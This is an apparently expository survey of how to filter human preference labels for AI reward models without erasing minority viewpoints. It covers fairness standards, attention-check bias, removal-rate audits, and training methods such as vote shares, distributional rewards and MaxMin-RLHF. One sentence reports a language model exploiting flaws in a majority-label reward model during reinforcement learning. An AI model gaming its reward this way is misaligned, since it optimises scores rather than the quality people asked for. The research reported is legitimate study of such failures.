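Stray proposed the last of these in 2025 and called it "maximum equal approval". A researcher first finds the Pareto frontier, the set of answers for which no alternative pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The researcher then picks the answer in that set with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

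Suppose a user asks whether the country needs stricter gun laws, and 60% of people think it does. The table uses average scores across the 20 issues in Stray and colleagues' study as stand-ins for approval on this question. GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers. The balanced one gives each side a short paragraph and ends with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

| Answer | Approval from supporters of stricter laws | Approval from opponents |
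|---|---|---|
| Argues for stricter laws | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Argues against stricter laws | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Model's ordinary answer | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Under majority rule, the model always argues for stricter laws, because the larger side likes that answer most. Opponents rate that answer at 0.47.

A model could give each side proportional influence by arguing for stricter laws 60% of the time and against them 40% of the time. Supporters' average approval would then be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.48, or 0.64, and opponents' would be 0.58. Both sides would be happier with the balanced answer. Giving each user the answer for their own side would raise approval to about 0.75, but Stray and colleagues prefer one source that everyone trusts to several that appeal to opposing camps.

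The balanced answer is best by the other two standards. Its lowest score, 0.68, is higher than any other answer's lowest score, and its gap of 0.01 is the smallest in the table. In the actual study, the balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%.

These two standards can still conflict. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one that the two sides score 0.80 and 0.65, and another that they score 0.64 and 0.66. The first better protects the worst-off side, because its lower score is 0.65 rather than 0.64. The second comes closer to equal approval, even though it lowers one side's score by 0.16 and raises the other's by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues note that the conflict disappears if the possible answers form a continuous range that includes one both sides rate equally. On their data, switching between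 the standards made little difference.

Equal approval also gives both sides the same weight, even if 2% of people hold a view and 98% reject it. Stray and colleagues allow for a version that takes size into account, but someone must still decide which positions count as sides. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought there was no legitimate other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. The researchers attribute such drops to people's dislike of seeing the opposing view included at all.

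Majority rule is the standard most favourable to filtering, since a filter can delete the minority's labels without changing the winner. But Coyne notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can win on other issues. Filtering out regular dissenters takes that chance away, and in the earlier example of the unsafe elderly driver, it even reversed the majority's verdict.

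The other standards allow less filtering. In the gun law example, a rule like HelpSteer2's would cut the opponents' share of the labels from 40% to about 32%, which violates proportional influence. Protecting the worst-off side or equalising approval requires separate ratings from each side, so a developer can't apply either standard once a filter has removed one side's ratings.

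## Cleaning feedback without removing dissent, and checking the result

A developer who wants to keep both sides' ratings has to plan for it before collecting any labels. The filters described so far mostly estimate from the labels alone whether someone made a mistake, because nobody recorded anything else. Recording more costs money and takes annotators' time, but it lets the developer look for carelessness directly.

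### What to record during collection

The easiest measure is to store an anonymous code for the annotator with every label. Without one, a developer can't tell whether 20 unusual labels came from 20 people who each made one mistake or from one person with a consistent view. The codes put privacy at risk, because hundreds of linked answers about religion, family and politics may reveal who someone is even without a name.

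Some background information about annotators is also useful, especially their languages, but few researchers report it. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but language proficiency for only 24.0% and annotator training for 18.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against collecting sensitive personal data where it is unnecessary or unsafe, so questions about ethnicity or politics should be voluntary.

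Each annotator should see some items twice, since repeats expose random mistakes. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes a project in which every set of tasks contained one repeated recording and two test recordings.

The choices on the answer form also affect which opinions get recorded. Suppose a parent thinks both answers about the teenager's private messages are poor, because one ignores the danger and the other ignores the child's trust. If the parent has to choose a winner, they may pick one at random, and the label will later look like a careless mistake. Options for "both are bad" and "equally good" avoid this, though a tie is also the easiest answer for someone who doesn't want to think. Xu, Santosh and Plank add that even individual pairwise labels hide fine differences of opinion, and recommend combining comparisons with ratings. When one person marks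 both answers as bad, the developer should also keep the other annotators' labels, which the HelpSteer3-Preference team did not do.

Asking annotators to explain their choices can help distinguish dissent from mistakes. Suppose an annotator prefers answer B, which recommends reading the messages. If the reason is "her safety matters more than an argument", the label is a dissenting judgement, but if it is "this one respects her privacy", the annotator clicked the wrong answer. Writing a reason takes longer than clicking, so a developer might ask for reasons on a random quarter of the labels.

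### Test questions

Test questions show whether annotators are reading if people with very different values would all answer them the same way. *Play Favorites* (2025) made its test questions by pairing a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, reversing the word order within sentences, or deleting up to a third of the characters. It removed annotators who repeatedly failed to rate these answers low, and other annotators redid their work.

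*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a riskier kind of test. Native speakers judged whether content was inappropriate in its values, and 10 of the 50 items in each batch had already received a preliminary verdict of inappropriate. The team considered the work in a language satisfactory if annotators agreed with more than 95% of these verdicts, a test that a careful annotator with unusual values would fail.

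The number of questions and answer choices affects how many people a test misjudges. Suppose each annotator gets five questions, and the developer dismisses anyone who answers two or more incorrectly. Someone who clicks at random will pass 1.6% of the time if each question has four choices, and 19% of the time if it has two. An attentive annotator who gets 5% of test questions wrong has a 2.3% chance of dismissal.

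### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used most of these measures for Community Alignment, a public preference dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In 2025, 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and 2,582 prompts have labels from at least ten people. Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

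The team also changed how it produced the answers, because cleaning can't recover a view that annotators had no chance to express. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers are secular, a religious annotator has to choose by length or tone, and the label doesn't show how important faith is.

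The researchers measured the problem along two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. When models wrote four separate answers to an everyday prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values and 30% included one with survival values. Asking for four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of answer makes a second of the same type less likely. In Community Alignment, annotators first saw three answers from this method and one ordinary answer, then four from this method in each later turn.

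An experiment with the prompts from PRISM suggests that varied answers make a large difference to training. The researchers had GPT-4o pick whichever answer better expressed a given value, then trained models on those labels. With DPO and varied answers, Llama-3.1-8B expressed traditional values better than the version without this training in 81% of comparisons. With ordinary answers, it did so in 49% to 56%. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from each kind of data but doesn't show what people would choose.

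Community Alignment's quality checks began with ten training tasks for every annotator. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one answer was an essay, while the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The team removed anyone who failed two or more tests. Auditors also rated the reasons annotators gave for their choices. A group of 500 annotators could start the main work only once it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and at least 85% of its audited reasons were of medium or high quality.

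During the main collection, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text or appeared to write with AI tools. In all, it removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks, a number equal to about a tenth of the final pool. None of the checks the paper describes compares an annotator's choices with the majority's.

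Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people failed each check. With ten training tasks, the average annotator would have seen about one attention test, so the two-failure rule may have caught few people in that phase, and the audits of reasons may have caught many more. That would matter because an auditor might rate an argument as poor work if they find it unconvincing. It is safer to judge a reason by whether it refers to the answers the annotator saw.

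### Biases in the checks themselves

All annotators had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor could audit them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may not represent populations where English isn't spoken at all. The rule could also affect which recruits the checks remove. A Brazilian who thinks carefully in Portuguese may write a short, vague reason in English, or paste in a translation that looks like AI writing. The paper's description of its checks gives no removal rates by country or language, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

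Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many finished late or not at all. The team ran a second round of collection to recruit more people from underrepresented groups. It also selected a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

Studies of online surveys suggest that attention checks may exclude some groups more than others. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review of earlier work, reports that women, older adults, professionals and students pass more often, as do Americans compared with people elsewhere. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* reports that, in a sample of 407 US college students, Black students were more likely to fail at least one check, while gender, age and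 ethnicity made no significant difference. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, warn that the checks can also screen out people with strong symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or low conscientiousness. They call this a "shadow" bias because researchers rarely notice or report it.

Despite these findings, the checks do detect carelessness. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* notes that people who fail them also tend to rush. However, a strict cutoff can magnify a small difference in reading difficulty. If working in a second language raises an attentive person's chance of getting each question wrong from 5% to 10%, their chance of dismissal in the five-question test rises from 2.3% to 8.1%. Developers can reduce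 this effect by writing test questions in the annotator's own language, accepting reasons in that language, and letting people appeal, but they would have to pay for translation and for auditors who can read the answers.

### Screening conduct before opinion

Cleaning should start by checking how people worked, such as whether they failed test questions or finished implausibly fast. A filter based only on opinions is most dangerous on subjective topics. Quality control such as filtering is also more common on these topics. Among studies that used crowdworkers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found it in 72% of those on subjective and social language, compared with 62.5% of the rest.

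Some signs of bad conduct are ambiguous. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers, excluded workers who "overwhelmingly favored the same option". The five workers whose counts it published had picked their favourite option between 65% and 72% of the time. These workers may have been careless, but a diligent worker would have produced similar counts if two-thirds of the correct answers were the same. In a task about harm, an annotator who honestly finds most answers harmless would also look like a spammer.

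Preference pairs allow a fairer test. If the software shows the two answers in random order, an annotator's opinion about privacy can't make them consistently prefer the answer on the left. An annotator who picks the left answer in 90 of 100 pairs is almost certainly not comparing the answers. Randomising the order is easy, but the developer has to record which side each answer appeared on.

Annotators who fail a check can be retrained rather than dismissed immediately. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of online comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, reports that test items made up 2% of the work, and that the team paused annotators who fell below the required agreement, retrained them and tested them again before they continued. The affected batches were also reviewed. This approach takes supervisors' time but keeps the annotator. It suits a task with a rulebook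 better than one about personal opinions, where retraining could teach people to give the expected answer. The team also admitted only annotators with a kappa of at least 0.65, so strong dissenters might have been excluded from the start.

If spammers remain after these checks, a developer can use agreement scores as a last resort. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on that basis.

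### Reviewing flagged labels

A detector such as a reward model can still help by choosing which labels a person reviews. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark about what people imply without saying it, used disagreement between annotators for the same purpose. When three annotators chose three different emotions, an expert decided whether the scenario was ambiguous or someone had made a mistake. The team refused to treat low agreement as evidence of poor work, and the published files include the expert's notes on 72 scenarios. But when two annotators agreed, their label became the official one without this review, so a lone dissenter had no effect on it.

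Reviewers should check whether the annotator made a mistake, not whether they themselves agree with the label. As VariErr showed, the original annotator is often the best person to ask, because they can confirm a dissenting label or withdraw a misclick.

Reviewing every flagged label may take too long. If a detector flags 2,000 of 10,000 labels and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 200 takes less than seven hours and estimates the share of real mistakes to within about 7 percentage points. If 95% of the sample are mistakes, deleting the remaining flagged labels may be reasonable. If only half are, the developer should review the remaining flagged labels or leave them in. If a reviewer must act on a label without being sure it is wrong, removing it is safer than flipping it.

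Whatever the decision, the developer should keep the original data and a log of the rule, the score, the reviewer's decision and the reason. These records make it possible to reverse a bad rule and carry out the checks below. The developer must still be able to delete the data of anyone who withdraws consent, as European law can require.

### Comparing removal rates

Suppose a developer has 800 annotators in group A and 200 in group B, such as native and non-native speakers of the task's language. Cleaning removes 40 people from A and 30 from B.

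| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rates | 40/800 and 30/200 | 5% and 15% |
| Gap in removal rates | 15% − 5% | 10 points |
| Ratio of removal rates | 15%/5% | 3 |
| Survival ratio | 85%/95% | 0.89 |
| Group B's share of annotators | from 200/1,000 to 170/930 | from 20% to 18.3% |

The 95% interval for the gap is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/800 + 0.15 × 0.85/200)

or about 5 to 15 points. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance.

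The survival ratio nevertheless passes the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from US employment law that calls for scrutiny of a selection process if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The test suits hiring, where most applicants may fail, but works poorly for a filter that keeps nearly everyone, because the ratio can't fall below 0.8 unless the filter removes more than 20% of some group. In this example, the developer could remove 48 people from group B, at almost five times the rate for group A, and still pass.

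The change in Group B's share, by contrast, measures how much influence the group loses over the training data. A fall from 20% to 18.3% would probably change an average model little. But the loss can accumulate over several rounds of filtering, and three rounds at the same rates would reduce the share to 15.2%. The audit should therefore compare the final dataset with the people who first applied. It should also count labels as well as people, because some annotators do far more work than others.

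The removal rates matter most to the annotators, because people in group B were three times as likely to have their work discarded. The share of labels on contested questions matters more to users of the model. If the 30 people removed from B included everyone who held a particular view, the filter eliminated that view even though it kept 85% of the group.

### Separating higher error from dissent

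A gap in removal rates could arise because group B made more mistakes or because the filter treated the group's opinions as mistakes. Test questions can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the filter removed everyone who failed the test questions, including 32 people in group A. The table shows two possible results for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rate | Group B, higher error rate |
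|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test questions | 32 of 800 (4%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Passed but removed anyway | 8 of 768 (1.0%) | 22 of 192 (11.5%) | 6 of 176 (3.4%) |

If the groups fail equally often, carelessness can't explain the gap. In that case, the filter removed 22 people in group B who had read the test questions properly, and the developer should read their reasons and consider restoring their labels. If 12% of group B failed, its higher failure rate explains most of the gap, and the remaining difference of about 2 points could be due to chance. The developer should then find out whether the test questions were harder for group B, for example because of the language.

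Simply equalising the removal rates would be a mistake. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that enforcing equal outcomes can do harm when one group's labels contain more errors and the method ignores this. In the higher-error case, lowering group B's removal rate to 5% would restore 20 people, at least 14 of whom had failed the test questions. Their careless labels would obscure the views of the group's other members.

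### Auditing by opinion

Developers often don't know their annotators' demographics, but they can group annotators by their answers. They shouldn't guess someone's ethnicity from a name. A program compares each pair of annotators on items both have judged, and puts those who agree unusually often in the same cluster. The developer then calculates each cluster's removal rate. In the earlier example of eleven annotators, the two dissenters would form a cluster with a removal rate of 100%.

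This audit is useful even when demographics are known, because people in the same group often disagree. It has to include the annotators the filter removed, which is another reason to keep the raw data. A cluster may consist of spammers who all click the same answer, so the developer should check each cluster's results on the test questions before concluding that it represents a viewpoint.

Clustering works only if annotators judge some of the same items, and such overlap is rare in preference datasets. Community Alignment's shared prompts help provide it. A developer could instead give everyone the same 30 items on contested topics. At 50 cents a label, that would cost $15,000 for 1,000 annotators.

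Small groups remain hard to audit by either method. If a group has 20 members and the filter removes three, the removal rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. A developer who compares 20 groups at this confidence level should also expect about one false alarm. When groups are this small, reading the removed labels may reveal more than any calculation.

### Training with and without the removed labels

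A filter can remove feedback from every group at the same rate and still change the model. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2024), Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues compared how often standard cleaning tools flagged records from different groups in five datasets about people's income, credit and health. Missing values were more common in the records of disadvantaged groups, but the researchers otherwise found little evidence that error rates differed between groups. They then trained and evaluated more than 26,000 models, and found that cleaning made models less fair more often than it made them fairer.

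Correcting suspected label errors usually improved accuracy, but its effect on gaps between groups depended on the measure. It tended to narrow the gap in the share of deserving people who received a favourable prediction, and to widen the gap in the share of favourable predictions that were correct. The study didn't use preference data, but its lesson about choosing a measure before seeing the results also applies to such data.

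A developer can check a preference filter by training the three models described earlier: one on all the labels, one on the cleaned labels, and one on a random selection the same size as the cleaned set. Training each model several times shows how much the results vary by chance. Yeh and Li did not include the random selection in their comparison. They also fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers before DPO, so the filter affected two stages of training. A developer with a similar process should repeat both stages for each model.

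The developer should then test the models on annotators whose labels were not used in training. It should set these annotators aside before filtering and remove only those who fail the conduct checks. A suitable score is the log loss (lower is better), −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the label a person chose.

For a pair that divides annotators 80 to 20, the filter described earlier, which cuts the minority's share of labels to 5.8%, produces these results with perfectly fitted reward models:

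| Test labels | Loss without filter | Loss with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Majority annotators | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Minority annotators | 1.61 | 2.85 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Everyone, after the same filter | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Filtering makes the model better at predicting the majority and much worse at predicting the minority. The unfiltered model scores better on everyone's labels, but the filtered model appears better if the developer also filters the test labels. Plain accuracy would show no difference between the models, because both favour answer A and so match 80% of the original labels.

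If the cleaned model does better on undisputed questions and predicts every opinion cluster as well as before, the filter has probably removed mistakes. If its predictions for one cluster get worse, and those of the model trained on a random selection don't, the filter has removed part of a viewpoint. The developer can then use the log to find the rule responsible, restore the labels of people who passed the conduct checks, and train again.

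Training a reward model takes much less compute than training a full assistant, so the comparison can start with reward models. If they differ on questions that matter, the comparison should extend to full assistants, since the last step of training can magnify such differences.

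## Training on feedback that still contains disagreement

A developer who keeps the dissenting labels can still lose them in training, because an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Suppose a chatbot answering the question about a teenager's private messages can advise parents to respect the teenager's privacy, to read the messages, or to compromise by talking first and reading only if there are signs of danger. Among the annotators, 80% care most about privacy and 20% about safety. The table shows how much each group values each answer, from 0 to 10.

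| Answer | Privacy group (80%) | Safety group (20%) | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect privacy | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Read the messages | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Averaging selects the privacy answer, although that answer has no value for a fifth of the people. A rule that protects the worst-off group selects the compromise. Deciding which rule is fairer depends on values, but the rules also need different data, and ordinary preference labels don't contain enough information for all of them.

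### Training on vote shares

The simplest change is to train on the share of annotators who chose each answer instead of on the winner. If a share s chose answer A and the reward model gives A a probability p, the loss for that pair is

−s ln(p) − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals s, whereas a majority label sets s to 1 and pushes p towards 100%.

Researchers call these shares soft labels. A developer can instead train on each vote separately. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that both methods minimise the same loss on average, but training on separate votes makes the steps noisier where annotators disagree.

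Training on vote shares, the proportion of annotators who chose each label, works well in classification. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* on sentence inference, politeness and ambiguous images. The models were at least as accurate as those trained on majority labels, and their predictions were closer to the annotators' actual split, with KL divergence 32% lower on average.

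The results for preference pairs are more mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B that were trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels. With MultiPref as training data, the vote-share models were less accurate on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but more accurate on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%). With HelpSteer3, they did slightly better on both. The researchers also used the MultiPref reward models for reinforcement learning. Answers soon got worse under the majority-label model, which the researchers attribute to the language model exploiting flaws in the scores. They don't report such a rapid decline for vote shares.

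Training on graded labels can still underweight dissent. In FGD-Align, Pan and colleagues replace DPO's single winner with a consensus strength between 0 and 1. Their model identified the preferred answer in 90% of MultiPref's high-agreement pairs, compared with 79.5% for DPO trained on majority labels. But the procedure sorts annotators by how close they are to the consensus and gives most of the weight to those in the middle of the list. With four annotators and the paper's settings, the person furthest from the consensus gets about 7% of the weight, rather than the 25% an equal split would give. If three people slightly prefer A (0.7) and one strongly prefers B (0.1), the strength is about 0.65, compared with a plain average of 0.55. The earlier step that estimates the consensus can give the dissenter no weight.

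Measuring the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair takes several labels per pair. Even a panel of five drawn at random has a 33% chance of including nobody from a 20% minority. Most public datasets have only one label per pair, and in that case the adjustment that *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes for uncertain preferences has no effect. A reward model can estimate the missing shares, but it may already have learned mostly from the majority.

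Even accurate vote shares don't lead to the compromise. If everyone votes for whichever answer they value more, the privacy answer beats each alternative 80 to 20. The votes show how many people dissented, but not that the dissenters would have been fairly happy with the compromise.

### Predicting a range of scores

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

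P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. A developer can then penalise answers that divide people. Subtracting half a standard deviation from each mean leaves the privacy answer with 6.0 and the compromise with 6.6. The compromise wins whenever the penalty is between a third of a standard deviation and the point where the scores lose any practical meaning, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

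The original 2023 method was poor at finding divided questions in real data. Zhang and colleagues, who had shown that ordinary reward models can't recognise such questions, tested the method on MultiPref. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than an undivided one. The method scored 0.549, where guessing gives 0.5. It also predicted only 53.3% of individual preferences correctly, compared with 64.8% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on all the labels.

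The improved version also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, and it accounts for people judging similar answers alike. It raised the detection score to 0.615 and accuracy to 66.4%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each of five ratings reached a detection score of 0.648. These models could help a developer choose which questions need more labels, but they still miss too many questions that divide annotators to replace the annotators themselves.

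Fang and colleagues identified a more basic problem. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as does adding the same number to every mean. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine how good an answer is or how widely opinions vary. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the shares above each threshold, then

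σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and 84% of people place an answer above the first and 50% above the second. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a standard deviation of 4 and a mean of 8.

These are the figures for the privacy answer, but the method couldn't recover them from the two groups in the example. The same 80% of people place that answer above both thresholds, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't describe people who score an answer either 10 or 0.

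In the experiments, AI models supplied the threshold labels. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and MultiPref as the training data, RewardBench accuracy rose from 71.7% under plain vote shares to 80.4%, but PPE-P accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the judge's knowledge of correct answers rather than from representing human disagreement more accurately.

Newer reward models can represent a distribution of scores with several peaks. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each of a series of separate scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that real annotators' ratings often form clusters instead of varying slightly around an average, and that its model predicts several peaks more often where people disagree more.

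*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead represents the disagreement with several weighted reward models. The combined weight of the models that prefer an answer should match the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, a privacy model with a weight of 80% and a safety model with a weight of 20% would match perfectly. A developer can then train a language model on each reward model. With these language models, the developer can show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

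The researchers prove that a small set of reward models can come close to matching the annotators, and their trained sets were more accurate than the best possible single reward model. They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme preferences without losing much average accuracy, but this is another filter. Removing a model with 5% of the weight from a perfectly matched set adds at most 0.0025 to the average squared error, even if that model was the only one representing a small minority.

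### Choosing a jury

Vote shares also can't reveal which groups exist. In the example, privacy beats compromise, privacy beats reading, and compromise beats reading, each by 80 to 20. A different population would vote in exactly the same way:

- 60% prefer privacy, then compromise, then reading
- 20% prefer compromise, then reading, then privacy
- 20% prefer privacy, then reading, then compromise

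Nobody in this population ranks reading the messages first, so a developer who assumed that a fifth of people did would be protecting a group that doesn't exist. The developer could check whether the group exists by linking the labels each person gave.

In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues used a method called jury learning to detect toxic comments. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. The developer decides which groups should sit on a jury and in what proportions. The program then draws annotators to fill the seats, predicts their labels and combines them. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

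Suppose a jury of twelve judges the three answers by average score. The privacy answer wins if the safety group has two or three seats, and it ties with the compromise at four. The compromise wins at five to seven seats, and the answer that favors reading the messages wins at eight or more. The developer still decides how much the minority counts, but critics can see and dispute that decision if the developer publishes the seat allocation.

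Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein developed the idea for offensive text in 2023. Their model predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it, so a developer can consider the group's predicted ratings even when its members are a small minority of annotators. The model can predict ratings from annotators' demographic details and survey answers, without an ID that links each person's ratings.

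A jury of predicted annotators can represent minority views only if the model predicts those annotators' judgements accurately. This is difficult when someone has labelled only ten items, because the model has little to learn from besides their demographics, which explain little of the variation in many judgements. If the model predicts the majority view for them, adding them to the jury only adds more majority votes.

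### What annotator information makes possible

Shirali and colleagues worked out in 2025 what a developer can learn from different amounts of information about annotators. They assume that people fall into types that score answers differently, and that the developer wants one model that maximises the average score.

With anonymous labels, no method can reliably learn which answer people value most on average. Two populations can have the same averages but vote very differently. For example, if 99% of the second population are indifferent and the other 1% feel everything 100 times as strongly as people in the first, the averages match, but nearly all of the second population's votes are random. For a dataset of any given size, the indifferent share can be large enough to hide which answer has the highest average.

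Direct preference optimization (DPO) ranks answers by how often they would beat the other answers in the dataset, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues applied the rule to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 of them (20%) and the top choice for 136.

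The smallest useful addition is knowing that two labels came from the same person. As with repeated questions, such labels can show whether a population is divided or everyone in it wavers. The two questions can differ, because a model can learn which choices go together and estimate from this how much preferences vary between people. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct DPO. The correction moves the trained model closer to the best average, but not exactly to it.

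If every type of annotator labels every pair, a developer can train a language model with a consistent method, meaning one that reaches the best average given enough data. But the consistent method that Shirali and colleagues found uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They also prove that with more than three types, any consistent method that trains the language model directly on the labels, as DPO does, must ignore every pair with any disagreement.

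This resembles a consensus filter, but here unanimous labels do carry information about the minority. People sometimes choose the answer they like less, more often when their preference is slight. Comparing how often everyone agrees on A with how often everyone agrees on B therefore reveals the combined strength of their preferences.

Such agreement can be very rare. Suppose four types have the privacy group's scores and one has the safety group's, and all of them choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. When they compare the privacy answer with the compromise, all five agree only about 0.2% of the time. When they do, they choose the privacy answer about 400 times as often as the compromise, which correctly reflects its higher average score. But the developer has to discard roughly 490 sets of five labels for each one it can use.

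Shirali and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The trained reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training, and DPO improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers repeated each simulated vote until all three types agreed. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of consistency but leaves out its main drawback, which is that real annotators would have to be asked repeatedly.

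The practical alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the pairs using the averages, and use DPO. This uses all the data and is consistent if each reward model is accurate, but it requires more training and storage, and enough labels from every type.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Averaging still selects the privacy answer, even with perfect information. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the training objective itself therefore puts minorities at a disadvantage. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a different objective, MaxMin-RLHF. It trains a reward model for each group u and then looks for the language model that maximises

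the lowest value across groups of (average score for group u − β × drift from the starting model)

Without the drift penalty, the best single answer in the example is the compromise, whose lowest score is 6. If the language model can vary its answers, it can raise both groups' average scores to about 6.4 by giving the compromise ten times out of eleven and recommending reading the messages the other time.

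Group-robust preference optimization, from the same year, adapts DPO in a similar way. It concentrates training on the group whose labels the model predicts worst, which isn't necessarily the group that gets the worst answers. If a group's members are evenly split, the average loss on their labels can't fall below 0.69, however good the model is. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the worst-off rule as the extreme case of a wider family of objectives, which gives developers less drastic options.

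Shirali and colleagues' analysis exposes a weakness in the worst-off rule. Comparisons show only the differences between a group's scores, so a developer could add 10 to all of the safety group's scores without changing any predicted vote. The averages would all rise by 2, so their order would not change. But the lowest scores would become 10 for the privacy answer, 7 for the compromise and 0 for reading, so the worst-off rule would now select the privacy answer.

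The rule therefore needs ratings on a scale that means the same thing to both groups, or another fixed reference point. One option is to measure how many points each answer falls below each group's favourite. The largest shortfall is 10 points for the privacy answer, 10 for the reading answer and 4 for the compromise. These figures stay the same whatever number the developer adds. This method still assumes that a point means the same to both groups.

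MaxMin-RLHF also works less well for small minorities. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the original film-review experiment and found that the method approached equal treatment only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. With fewer labels, the minority's reward model is inaccurate, so the method optimizes for a distorted version of the minority's preferences.

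Their alternative uses all the labels to learn features that matter to everyone, and uses each group's own labels only to decide how much weight those features get. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied a simulated minority in two tasks. The minority wanted short, positive text in the film-review task and detailed explanations in the maths task. A model trained with the groups' true scores reached 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

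| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task, it did worse than MaxMin when the minority was 15% or 20%, perhaps because the minority had enough labels for its own model at those sizes. Filtering matters for these methods because a rule like HelpSteer2's, which can cut a 20% minority to 5.8% of the labels, would leave the minority with about as little data as in the 5% row.

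A compromise also gives no one their favourite answer. *Hidden Consensus* warns that training designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. If the chatbot knew each user's group, it could recommend privacy to one group and reading to the other, and both would get an answer worth 10.

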